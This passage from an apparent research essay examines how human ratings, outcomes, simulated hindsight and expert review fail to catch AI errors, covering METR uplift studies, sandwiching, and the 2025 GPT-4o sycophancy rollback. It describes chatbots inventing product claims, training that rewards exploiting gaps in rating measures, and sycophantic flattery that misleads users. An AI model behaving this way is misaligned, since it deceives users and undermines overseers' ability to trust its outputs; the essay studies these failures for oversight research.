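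In February 2026, METR thought that AI probably helped developers more than it had a year before, but that the data were very weak evidence of how much more. Surveys produce much larger estimates, and in May 2026 METR reported that participants in one estimated a median threefold change in their speed. METR gave several reasons to doubt the size of these estimates. One was that its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, reported smaller increases in the value of their work than any other group studied.

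A pilot in November 2026 avoided some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, participants could not hold back a task, and a computer can measure a program's running time. But the pilot compared two AI models, so its result does not replace the old estimate, which compared working with AI to working without it.

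The original finding about perception therefore still holds for the people and tools that METR studied in early 2025, but nobody has yet measured the same gap well with current tools. Because the tools have improved, developers who now report that AI makes them faster may be much closer to the truth. Their confidence alone doesn't show that they are right, since the developers in early 2025 were also confident.

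### What outcomes leave out

METR's difficulties show that outcomes can arrive too late. Liang and colleagues give a formula for how much an evaluator might miss by stopping early. If each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, then after N steps at most γ^(N+1) of the total possible value still lies ahead. For γ = 0.9, that limit is 31% after ten steps and 0.5% after 50. For γ = 0.99, it is still 60% after 50 steps. An evaluator can judge a recipe the same evening, but a developer may replace the AI system several times before learning whether its career advice was good.

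Raters never see some consequences. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 one was suitable, and the customer bought it. By the researchers' formula, the true utility was 770/950, or 0.81, so the customer lost about a fifth of the possible benefit. But a buyer learns only about the dishwasher they bought, which does have adjustable racks, so their rating after the purchase would be as favorable as their rating before it. Training on such ratings discourages false claims about the chosen item but does little to encourage the chatbot to mention a better one.

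The researchers also trained a version in which the simulated customer received full information about the options, and this brought satisfaction and utility closer together. In real life, full information is often unavailable because nobody sees what would have happened if the user had ignored the advice. There may also be no practical outcome to observe, since someone who believes the invented statistics about open-access journals may never make a decision that depends on them.

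Even when outcomes are visible, something other than the advice may have caused them. Customers who choose a careful financial adviser may have been careful with money already, so their good results are weak evidence about the adviser. Random assignment solves this problem, and in medicine randomized trials have overturned treatments that most experts endorsed. But a developer can only assign people to conditions they accept, as METR discovered, and many users would object if a chatbot chose its advice on a serious matter at random.

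An outcome can also be a poor proxy for what an AI developer cares about. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes research in which software developers with AI tools wrote much more code but did not release correspondingly more new software. Measuring the benefit by lines of code would have greatly overestimated it. METR fixed its tasks in advance because AI can lead people to write longer code for the same function or split one job into several. Training an AI system on an outcome measure also rewards it for exploiting whatever the measure leaves out, just as training on a rating does.

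People also have to interpret outcomes, and a shared belief can affect how they do so. Suppose a chatbot recommends a useless supplement for colds. Most colds clear up within a week or two without treatment, so most users who take the supplement will recover, and those who already believed in it will credit it. Waiting for the outcome does not correct their mistake, and neither would adding a thousand more users who share that belief. A comparison with people who did not take the supplement would reveal it.

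Even specialists with good data can find an outcome ambiguous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic did not let it publish had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain.

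### Good advice and good luck

An evaluator who knows how a decision turned out may also credit or blame the decision-maker for luck. Baron and Hershey demonstrated this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a physician decides to perform a heart bypass on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. In one version the operation succeeds and in another the man dies. Participants rated the physician's thinking as better when the operation succeeded, although the physician had the same information in both versions. The outcome influenced their ratings even though participants who were asked about this felt that it should not.

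It is sometimes right to take account of an outcome. In the simulated shop, the chatbot had access to the TV's listing, so the customer's discovery about 8K resolution showed that the chatbot had misreported information it had. The physician, however, could not have known that the bypass patient would die. Shop customers might make Baron and Hershey's error if the chatbot claimed 8K for a TV whose listing didn't specify a resolution and the TV happened to have it. They would be pleased with the purchase and rate the chatbot highly despite its invented claim.

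Luck is less likely to mislead a comparison based on many cases. Suppose good advice succeeds 80% of the time and poor advice 60%. With one outcome for each, the poor advice looks better 12% of the time, the good advice looks better 32% of the time, and they tie in the rest. With 100 independent outcomes for each, the poor advice looks better less than once in 1,000 comparisons. Luck averages away like the individual noise in a rating, but only if the outcomes are independent. In a rising stock market nearly all risky investments do well, so 100 customers may all be satisfied because of the same rise.

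Rare disasters are another exception. Suppose a piece of advice gains the user 1 unit in 99% of cases and loses them 200 in the other 1%. Users lose about 1 unit per use on average, but there is a 61% chance that 50 users in a row will all gain, and their hindsight feedback would then be uniformly positive. A careful evaluator who examined the reasoning behind the advice might notice the danger, so it can be useful to collect both the outcomes and judgments of the reasoning from people who do not know the outcomes.

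### When the outcomes are simulated

Exposing people to real consequences while training a chatbot is slow and sometimes unethical, so Liang and colleagues propose simulating them. A language model predicts what the user will do and what will happen next, and the evaluator sees that prediction when rating the advice. The simulator predicts the state of the world without access to the conversation. The researchers argue that its mistakes are therefore independent of the chatbot's output, and that training gives the chatbot no incentive to influence them.

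They tested how good the simulator had to be by replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with the chatbot's own model, which was ten times smaller. The small simulator was less accurate, but training with it still removed most of the damage in this shop. The chatbot reached a true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback.

The argument shows that the chatbot cannot cause the simulator to make a mistake through persuasion. But the simulator may still share the raters' mistakes, and the chatbot can exploit a mistake it did not cause. Suppose the simulator has learned from the internet that the useless supplement cures colds, and the raters believe this too. If the chatbot recommends the supplement and the simulated user takes it, the simulator will predict a quick recovery. An evaluator who sees this prediction will approve the advice, and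 training will make the chatbot give it more often.

As with a reward model, training will tend to favor recommendations that the simulator overrates. If the simulator overrates them because of misconceptions that raters also have, simulated hindsight will repeat the raters' errors, and a new panel will agree with the inflated ratings. If the simulator's errors come from elsewhere, human raters at least have a chance of noticing that something is wrong.

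The shop was a weak test of this because a list of features determined whether a TV was suitable. Medical or financial advice has no such list, so the simulator would have to rely on what it had learned about the world, much of it from human writing. Liang and colleagues also used the same large model as both customer and simulator. That model should reproduce a real customer's thinking, including the mistakes, when it plays the customer, but keep those mistakes out of the simulated world.

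A developer can check the simulator by following up a sample of real cases in which users received the advice that the trained system now gives most often. If the simulator predicts that 90% of users will benefit and only 60 of 100 randomly chosen users do, the gap is about six times the standard error. The developer still needs a way to tell who benefited that does not depend on the users' own belief in the advice and, for the supplement, a comparison group.

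## Experts as a check on lay raters, and the errors experts share

When the consequences of an output come too late to be useful, a developer can ask people who know more about the subject. An economist who studies academic publishing would see that the figures in the open-access answer, which misled the lay raters, are irrelevant to publishers' income. That objection is an independent signal because it rests on knowledge that the answer's confident style cannot change. A chemist with the same three minutes might know no more about publishing than the lay raters and approve the answer for the same reason they did. An expert who rejects the answer out of dislike for AI writing doesn't help either, because that expert would reject a correct answer too.

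Suppose a lay panel has approved 100 outputs, 20 of which are wrong. If experts approve 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, 76 outputs pass both groups and four of those (5%) are wrong. If experts instead approve 80% of the wrong ones, 88 pass and 16 of those (18%) are wrong, barely less than the 20% before expert review. These experts could still have an excellent record on wrong outputs in general, if lay raters also reject most of those. The developer therefore needs to know how often experts approve the wrong outputs that lay raters have approved.

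### Sandwiching

Research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are better than their supervisors at a task, uses an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra (2021) called sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then look for ways to help the less capable group reach the judgments of the more capable one. For health advice, the two groups could be people without medical training and doctors. In a comment on the proposal, Cotra agreed that the experts should contribute nothing to the training. The experts only grade the result, and can then expose mistakes that the non-experts made and were satisfied with. The non-experts practice for a time when no expert is better than the model.

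Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early test at Anthropic that used answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered 100 specialized exam questions, or 100 questions about long stories under a five-minute limit, while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
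|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People using the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of people using the model | 78% | 86% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90% | 94% |

Each human figure comes from only four people. The researchers hired five for each task but left out one whose unaided score (84% on the exam questions, 89% on the reading) was higher than the model's, because the sandwich design needs participants who do worse than the model. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which real supervisors would not have.

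The assisted participants still made mistakes together. Their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the exam questions and was wrong on 19% of them. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible false claims that they could not check. Voting improved accuracy by nine points on the reading task but by less than three on the exam questions. One possible reason is that readers could search the story for evidence themselves, while everyone answering exam questions depended on the same model for facts they did not know.

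Later work makes the original result look less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the exam data and found that participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. Part of the benefit could have come from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers on the rest. That would raise the score without anyone detecting the model's errors, and the advantage would shrink as models learned what the participants knew.

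Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and told them that it was usually but not always correct. Reading arguments for both possible answers beforehand gave no overall advantage, though it improved accuracy where the model was wrong. In their second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

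Some recent experiments also put AI systems in the human roles. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tested whether a series of simple multiple-choice questions could help non-experts specify a website. GPT-5's specifications met 67% of the intended requirements with this method and 50% after an ordinary conversation. In most of the tests, however, one language model played the non-expert and another replaced the expert judge, although people did score some of the finished websites. An AI judge may miss the same things as the AI system that wrote the specification, so its verdict is weaker evidence than one from experienced web developers.

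Finding suitable experts is difficult because each knows only a small area. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes a method for specialists who cannot identify the right answer but can reliably rule out a wrong one, as a cardiologist might rule out a heart condition without knowing what the patient has. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such oversight protocols in production.

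### When lay people and experts rate the same outputs

In medicine, experts can catch errors that lay people miss. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patient questions from a website where doctors had answered them, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians graded the AI answers for accuracy. In one experiment, 96 lay participants each judged ten answers without knowing who had written them. They considered 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. A panel of such people would have approved most of the answers that the physicians doubted.

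The physicians' grades are a less certain standard than the label "low accuracy" implies. Each physician could rate an answer's accuracy as yes, maybe or no, and one yes with three maybes was enough to put the answer in the low group, so some answers in that group may not have been wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI system had written the answers. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers as less accurate than doctors' answers, while six other physicians who did not know it found no significant difference. The two groups were made up of different people, which could explain some of the gap, but Shekar and colleagues interpret the gap as bias against AI. Developers who ask experts to judge an output should not tell them its source.

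Lay people do not always accept bad medical advice. In *But it sounded confident*, 115 participants judged a chatbot's advice in a series of scenarios. Only 27% agreed that inaccurate advice about chest pain was accurate, and 22% agreed that inaccurate advice about a rash was accurate. When the advice was accurate, agreement was mostly above 65%. Whether a lay panel needs an expert check seems to depend on the error, so a result from one set of medical answers may not apply to another.

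One expert may also be too few. For *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) collected 70 questions that hospital staff had sent to a drug information center in Hannover. Three doctors with one, four and 23 years of experience compared the center's answers with those of ChatGPT 3.5, without knowing which was which. They agreed almost perfectly that the center's answers were better, but they agreed poorly about which answers contained factual errors. A developer looking for errors would therefore have received a rather different list from each doctor.

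### Knowledge and taste

Patients and doctors both want medical advice to be right, so their disagreements are usually about facts, but expert and lay readers of literature may want different things. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked graduates of leading writing programs and three AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on individual authors' complete works and repeated the comparison. Twenty-eight writing program graduates and 516 college-educated general readers chose between a human and an AI passage without being told which was which. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means readers favored the AI passages.

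| | Writing graduates | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI models, match to the author's style | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Ordinary AI models, quality of writing | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| AI trained on the author's works, match to style | 8.16 | 16.65 |
| AI trained on the author's works, quality of writing | 1.87 | 5.42 |

The graduates strongly preferred the human passages at first, while general readers thought the AI passages were better written. After the extra training, both groups preferred the AI passages. The researchers estimated that graduates then chose them for quality 58% of the time and general readers 70%.

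Judging whether a passage resembles Han Kang's prose requires some knowledge of her books, so the graduates may have known more on that question. It is less clear whether they were better judges of quality. On the ordinary AI passages, the graduates agreed moderately with one another about quality (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while general readers hardly agreed at all (0.08). The graduates' agreement could come from shared education as well as shared skill. They had also written the human passages, though nobody judged their own, so they may have been recognizing the kind of writing their programs teach.

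A developer can partly separate an expert's knowledge from their taste by telling lay raters what the expert noticed. A rater who approved a medical answer will probably change their mind on learning that the dose is dangerous, because they wanted safe advice all along. But a reader who learns that a phrase is a cliché may still enjoy it, and they don't have to defer to the expert. If lay raters keep their judgment after hearing the objection, the expert has not shown that the judgment was mistaken.

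The graduates' change of mind also shows how an expert signal can weaken. The more strongly AI detection software flagged a passage, the less likely they had been to choose it, and clichés accounted for part of that effect. The software identified 97% of the ordinary AI passages but only 3% of those written after the extra training, and its scores then had much less to do with the graduates' choices. A passage with fewer clichés may well be better by their standards, but training can remove the features experts use to recognize bad output and leave other faults in place. A developer who relies on experts should therefore find out which features they are using.

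### What whole groups of experts have missed

Experts are also a population of raters who share training and habits. In a 2013 study by Drew and colleagues, described in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, small growths that can indicate cancer. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

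If each radiologist has a one in six chance of noticing the gorilla, a majority of a five-person panel will notice it only 4% of the time. At least one of the five will notice it 60% of the time, so a developer who reads individual comments would learn much more than one who counts votes. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that none of the untrained participants noticed the gorilla either, so expertise did not cause the failure. The radiologists were looking for nodules because the researchers had asked them to, and they might have seen the gorilla if asked whether anything in the scan was unusual. The experiment is therefore best treated as evidence of an error caused by rating conditions. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* also covers experiments with unexpected objects that, unlike gorillas, appear in real scans and matter clinically, such as a large breast mass.

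A belief that many heart specialists held led to a more harmful mistake. People who have irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s commonly prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to the drug or a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

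The specialists correctly saw from the heart recordings that the drugs suppressed the extra beats, and a second cardiologist looking at the same recordings would have confirmed it. But the specialists wrongly assumed that fewer extra beats meant fewer deaths. A panel of cardiologists drawn from those who prescribed the drugs would have judged the recordings much better than lay people, but would have been no less likely to make that assumption.

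### Errors in an exam written by experts

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a widely used test of AI models. Subject experts wrote its 2,500 questions, many of which are at the limits of academic knowledge. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions with a team of experts. The forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that the team found published research directly contradicting the official answers to 29% of them. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, later did its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

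*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger review. Outside specialists examined each question and its answer, the team compared the answers with repeated attempts by several AI models, and the team's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and marked the other 689 as uncertain, some because experts could not agree and others because nobody available had the right knowledge. More than 668 of the original answers may have been right, since a revision could also correct an ambiguous question or a faulty explanation.

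Humanity's Last Exam is a good current example of experts approving wrong answers, but not of an error that all experts share. Its reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Other experts found the mistakes when they had more time and consulted the literature.

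The way the exam's makers selected questions probably contributed too. They wanted questions that leading AI models could not answer, and a question with a wrong official answer easily meets that condition. Suppose that 5 of every 100 proposed questions have a wrong official answer, and that models fail 20% of the sound questions but 95% of the faulty ones. About 24 questions would remain, and roughly a fifth of them would be faulty. Training on human approval selects a system's outputs in a similar way.

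Zhai and colleagues report that AI models' accuracy rose by 30–40 percentage points after the correction on questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong. Better answer keys should raise accuracy, but some of the rise may come from how the questions were selected, because the reviewers found suspicious questions partly by looking for disagreement between the models and the official answers. This process would not have revealed a misconception that the models and the reviewers shared.

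### Assumptions that a whole community shares

The philosopher Helen Longino described this kind of error in general terms in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). Data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, and researchers normally find one another's doubtful assumptions through criticism. If everyone in a community makes the same assumption, nobody is in a position to criticize it, and they may not notice they are making it. In one of Longino's examples, anthropologists who believed that men's hunting had driven human evolution interpreted chipped stones found near early human remains as hunting tools. Others, who gave more weight to women's gathering, interpreted them as tools for preparing plants. Another anthropologist from the first group could have studied the stones carefully and still not thought of the second interpretation.

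Longino's remedy is criticism from people who start from different assumptions, in a community that takes such criticism seriously. That gives a developer a reason to choose a second group for how it differs from the first, and not only for its qualifications. The second group can show that a verdict depends on an assumption, but its own assumption may be the wrong one. CAST suggests that measuring outcomes is another way to find a shared error. Cardiologists ran that trial themselves, and some already doubted the value of suppressing extra heartbeats. They exposed the error by counting deaths, which they could do without agreeing about that value. Outcomes have limits, as the previous section described, but here they settled a question that specialists' opinions could not.

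### When a more independent source adds less

Most scientists and philosophers accept some form of the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than similar evidence, other things being equal. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, reviews models in which it fails. In one, by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is reliable with probability ρ and then always reports the truth. Otherwise it says yes with probability a, whatever the truth is. Two yeses multiply the odds that the hypothesis is true by

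1 + ρ / ((1 − ρ)a²)

if both come from one source, and by

(1 + ρ / ((1 − ρ)a))²

if they come from two independent sources. When ρ is 0.1 and a is 0.2, the single source multiplies the odds by 3.8 and the two sources by only 2.4. A source that answers at random would say yes twice only 4% of the time, so its consistency is a sign that it is reliable. Two separate sources that say yes once each have not passed that test.

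François Claveau changed only how an unreliable source behaves in the model. It now always gives the same answer, like a broken instrument, instead of answering at random, and a is the probability that this answer is yes. The table gives the probability that the hypothesis is true after two yes answers, starting from even odds.

| Two yeses from | Unreliable sources answer at random | Unreliable sources are stuck |
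|---|---|---|
| One source | 79% | 61% |
| Two independent sources | 71% | 71% |

In this version, a second answer from the same stuck instrument adds nothing, so an independent one is always better. Raters with a shared blind spot are more like the stuck instrument, so Bovens and Hartmann's result doesn't support asking similar raters again about a persuasive output. That result would apply if the worry were that the raters had been guessing.

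Claveau considered partly independent sources and found that more independence can sometimes lower confidence, even when each unreliable source gives a fixed answer regardless of the truth. Suppose each source has a 5% chance of being reliable, an 85% chance of always saying yes and a 10% chance of always saying no. By Claveau's formula, two yeses raise a 50% probability to 51.4% if the sources always fail together, 51.2% if they are slightly independent and 52.9% if they are fully independent. Landes argues that the formula is inconsistent and proposes a simpler measure of independence. Under that measure these drops in confidence disappear, though the failure in Bovens and Hartmann's model remains. In this example the dispute concerns 0.2 percentage points. Even full independence adds little because the sources are so unreliable, and the same is true of a second group of raters that is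 different but poorly informed.

### What to ask before trusting a second group

A developer should first find out whether experts catch the errors that lay raters missed. They could take 50 of the system's current outputs that lay raters approved but a separate check found to be wrong, for instance because a program failed its tests or a quotation was not in the passage. They should mix these with 50 correct outputs and have experts judge all 100 without knowing where any of them came from. If the experts reject 40 of the wrong outputs, their true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%. If they also reject 40 of the correct ones, their rejections don't help identify which outputs are wrong.

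The developer should next find out why the experts object. People's explanations of their own choices can be unreliable, but an expert who names a specific defect, such as a dose that is too high, has made a claim that somebody else can check. The developer should also list what the experts and lay raters have in common. Experts who get the same shortened passage, time limit or AI assistant as the lay raters may repeat their mistakes despite knowing more, and experts who all trained in the same field may add mistakes of their own.

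Finally, the developer has to know whether the experts' verdicts have already influenced the system. Once a reward model learns to predict those verdicts, more experts of the same kind are just another panel of similar raters, and the developer has to repeat the test on 50 wrong outputs after each round of training. The test would still miss problems that nobody has a separate check for. That is a reason to take experts' objections seriously even when they cannot yet explain them, like the unease some of OpenAI's expert testers felt about a GPT-4o update in 2025.

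## What happened when a deployed system was judged by its own users

OpenAI released a GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease because the first users to try it had liked it. The company finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, 2025, and began reversing it the following Monday. The update had made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

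### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. For the April update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

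Before the launch, OpenAI scored the model's replies on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of these tests measured sycophancy. The company then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, and looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. The trial users seemed to like the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that they were also more likely to come back daily.

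Staff who specialize in the model's behavior also talk to each new version before release, and some of them said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that these staff were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the company overruled people who had identified the problem, which is harder to excuse than overruling people who only felt that something was off.

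Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests outweigh its testers' unease. That is easier to see now that we know the outcome. To decide how much weight the unease deserved, OpenAI would also need to know how often the testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well.

### The trial as a fresh panel

The trial users came from the population whose ratings had helped shape the model. They also judged it under much the same conditions, in their own conversations and usually without an independent check on what it told them. If the thumbs ratings had trained the model to tell people their ideas were brilliant, new users who also liked hearing this would approve of it too, whether or not the ideas were any good.

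The trial users were not exactly equivalent to a new panel of similar raters. Some of them may have supplied training ratings themselves. The trial may also have drawn on a broader group than the training signal did, because the usage figures cover everyone in the trial, while thumbs ratings come only from people who choose to give them.

The update is also weak evidence about what caused the flattery, because OpenAI changed several things at once. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, it would have had to train two versions, identical except that only one used the signal, and assign users to them at random. It would also have had to measure whether the replies were right. Neither the trial nor the later complaints did this, since both recorded only users' opinions. The explanation of what went wrong comes from OpenAI. The Times reporting supports its main point, that training had given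 too much weight to exchanges users liked, but that reporting also traces back to OpenAI's internal investigation.

### Complaints from the same population

As soon as everyone had the update, people began to complain. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. The people complaining were ChatGPT users too, so many users could clearly recognize flattery. This suggests that the blind spot came partly from how OpenAI had collected its ratings. A thumbs-up records a user's reaction to one reply, soon after they read it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

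But the complaints don't show that the users who had liked the model changed their minds. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the critics as OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have been a small minority. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so if one in 1,000 complained, that would be 500,000 people, enough for a public scandal. A trial with 10,000 users would have included about ten such people, who would hardly have moved its averages. Asking the trial users for a second rating a week later would have helped to show whether people had changed their minds or different people had disagreed from the start.

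The critics may also have been judging different replies. In the trial, people mostly saw the chatbot praise their own ideas. After the launch, they could ask it deliberately silly questions and read the praise it gave strangers. Undeserved praise is easier to recognize when we already know the idea is bad, or when the idea is someone else's. If this is what happened, the same raters exposed the error mainly because they saw different replies, rather than because they had more time.

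The complaints also exposed only the most blatant version of the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which it had not withdrawn during about a month as the default for all users. Sam Altman, its chief executive, included that version when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it to avoid losing its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

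### Approval and judgment measured separately

Experiments can include the control group that the GPT-4o case lacked. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,405 people to receive replies that either endorsed their side of a personal conflict or disapproved of what they had done. In two of the three experiments, participants imagined being the person in a dilemma from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged that person to be in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of the endorsing replies, in points on a seven-point scale.

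| | Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

A developer who collected only the data in the first two rows would have concluded that the flattering replies were better. The replies also affected the letters participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones. Making the tone warmer or more mechanical made no significant difference to how far participants thought they were in the right, so the endorsement seems to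 have mattered more than the tone.

The endorsing replies moved participants away from the Reddit readers' verdict on the imagined conflicts, but no such outside standard exists for the real ones. Because Cheng and colleagues assigned people at random, the two groups should have had equally good cases on average, so at least one group must have misjudged its position. The experiment cannot show which, because the comparison chatbot disapproved of people instead of staying neutral. The researchers had considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

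The Reddit readers had only the poster's side of the story and still concluded that the poster was wrong, so people may be better at noticing undeserved support for a stranger than for themselves. A developer could run a simple check by asking some users to judge replies to other users' conflicts, with permission, and seeing whether their verdicts differ from those of the users who asked. Cheng and colleagues did not test this, and outside readers may share moral assumptions with the person asking.

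In another experiment, the most accurate chatbot received the worst ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four versions of one language model by varying its instructions. One was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one had no special instructions, and two were told to flatter the user, either mildly or strongly. The researchers first asked each version factual questions and had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong answer. At the end, the accuracy-first version still had the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions, 44.7% for the mildly flattering version and 8.7% for the strongly flattering one.

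Two hundred people then each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strong flatterer. For trust, it averaged 3.73, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary version and either flatterer, so a developer relying on these ratings would not have detected a model that abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure.

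The participants had little chance to notice this, however, because they were discussing matters of opinion. They may also have disliked how the accuracy-first version expressed disagreement, since the instructions affected both its manner and its judgments. Greater approval also did not always come with measurably worse results. All four versions led people to change their opinions about equally often, and in a second study, 198 people who used them to revise emails produced work of similar quality.

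Tasks with a known answer give clearer evidence of harm. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a rule about numbers. Of those given random examples that fit the rule, 29.5% found it, nearly five times the share among people who used an ordinary GPT chatbot. The ordinary chatbot behaved much like one told to give examples that confirmed the user's guess. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that a highly sycophantic assistant made novices worse at fixing machine learning programs, and that most did not notice the sycophancy.

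### Whether longer use changes the verdict

If brief ratings were the problem, people should like a flattering chatbot less the more they use it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks and varied how strongly it behaved like a friend, with humor, simulated emotion and interest in the user. After the first conversation, people rated the friendlier chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was four points. People also found moderate friendliness more appealing than extreme friendliness, which fits the reaction to the GPT-4o update.

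Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences like those used in training overestimate how much people will approve of such behavior later. They also found that people became more attached to the friendlier chatbots even as the appeal wore off. This makes the return rates in OpenAI's trial hard to interpret, because someone can keep coming back to a chatbot they enjoy less and less.

Other evidence counts against relying on time alone. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions. Users rated the flattering chatbot the most helpful throughout, and those who used it felt increasingly understood. They also scored slightly lower on satisfaction with their dealings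 with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

In one trial, Kirk and colleagues varied how friendly the chatbot was, and the novelty of a friendly manner can fade. In the other, Ibrahim and colleagues varied whether the chatbot took the user's side while keeping its instructions on tone the same. Users do not learn whether such a chatbot's advice was good by having more sessions with it, whereas the shoppers who gave hindsight ratings had learned what they had bought.

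Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. The flattering chatbot was chosen by 54.6%. These people tended to say it had understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice. Nearly half chose one of the alternatives, so a popular update can also have many critics. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines users' posts about ChatGPT, in which some people objected to the lack of pushback while others valued the validation as support.

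### What developers test now

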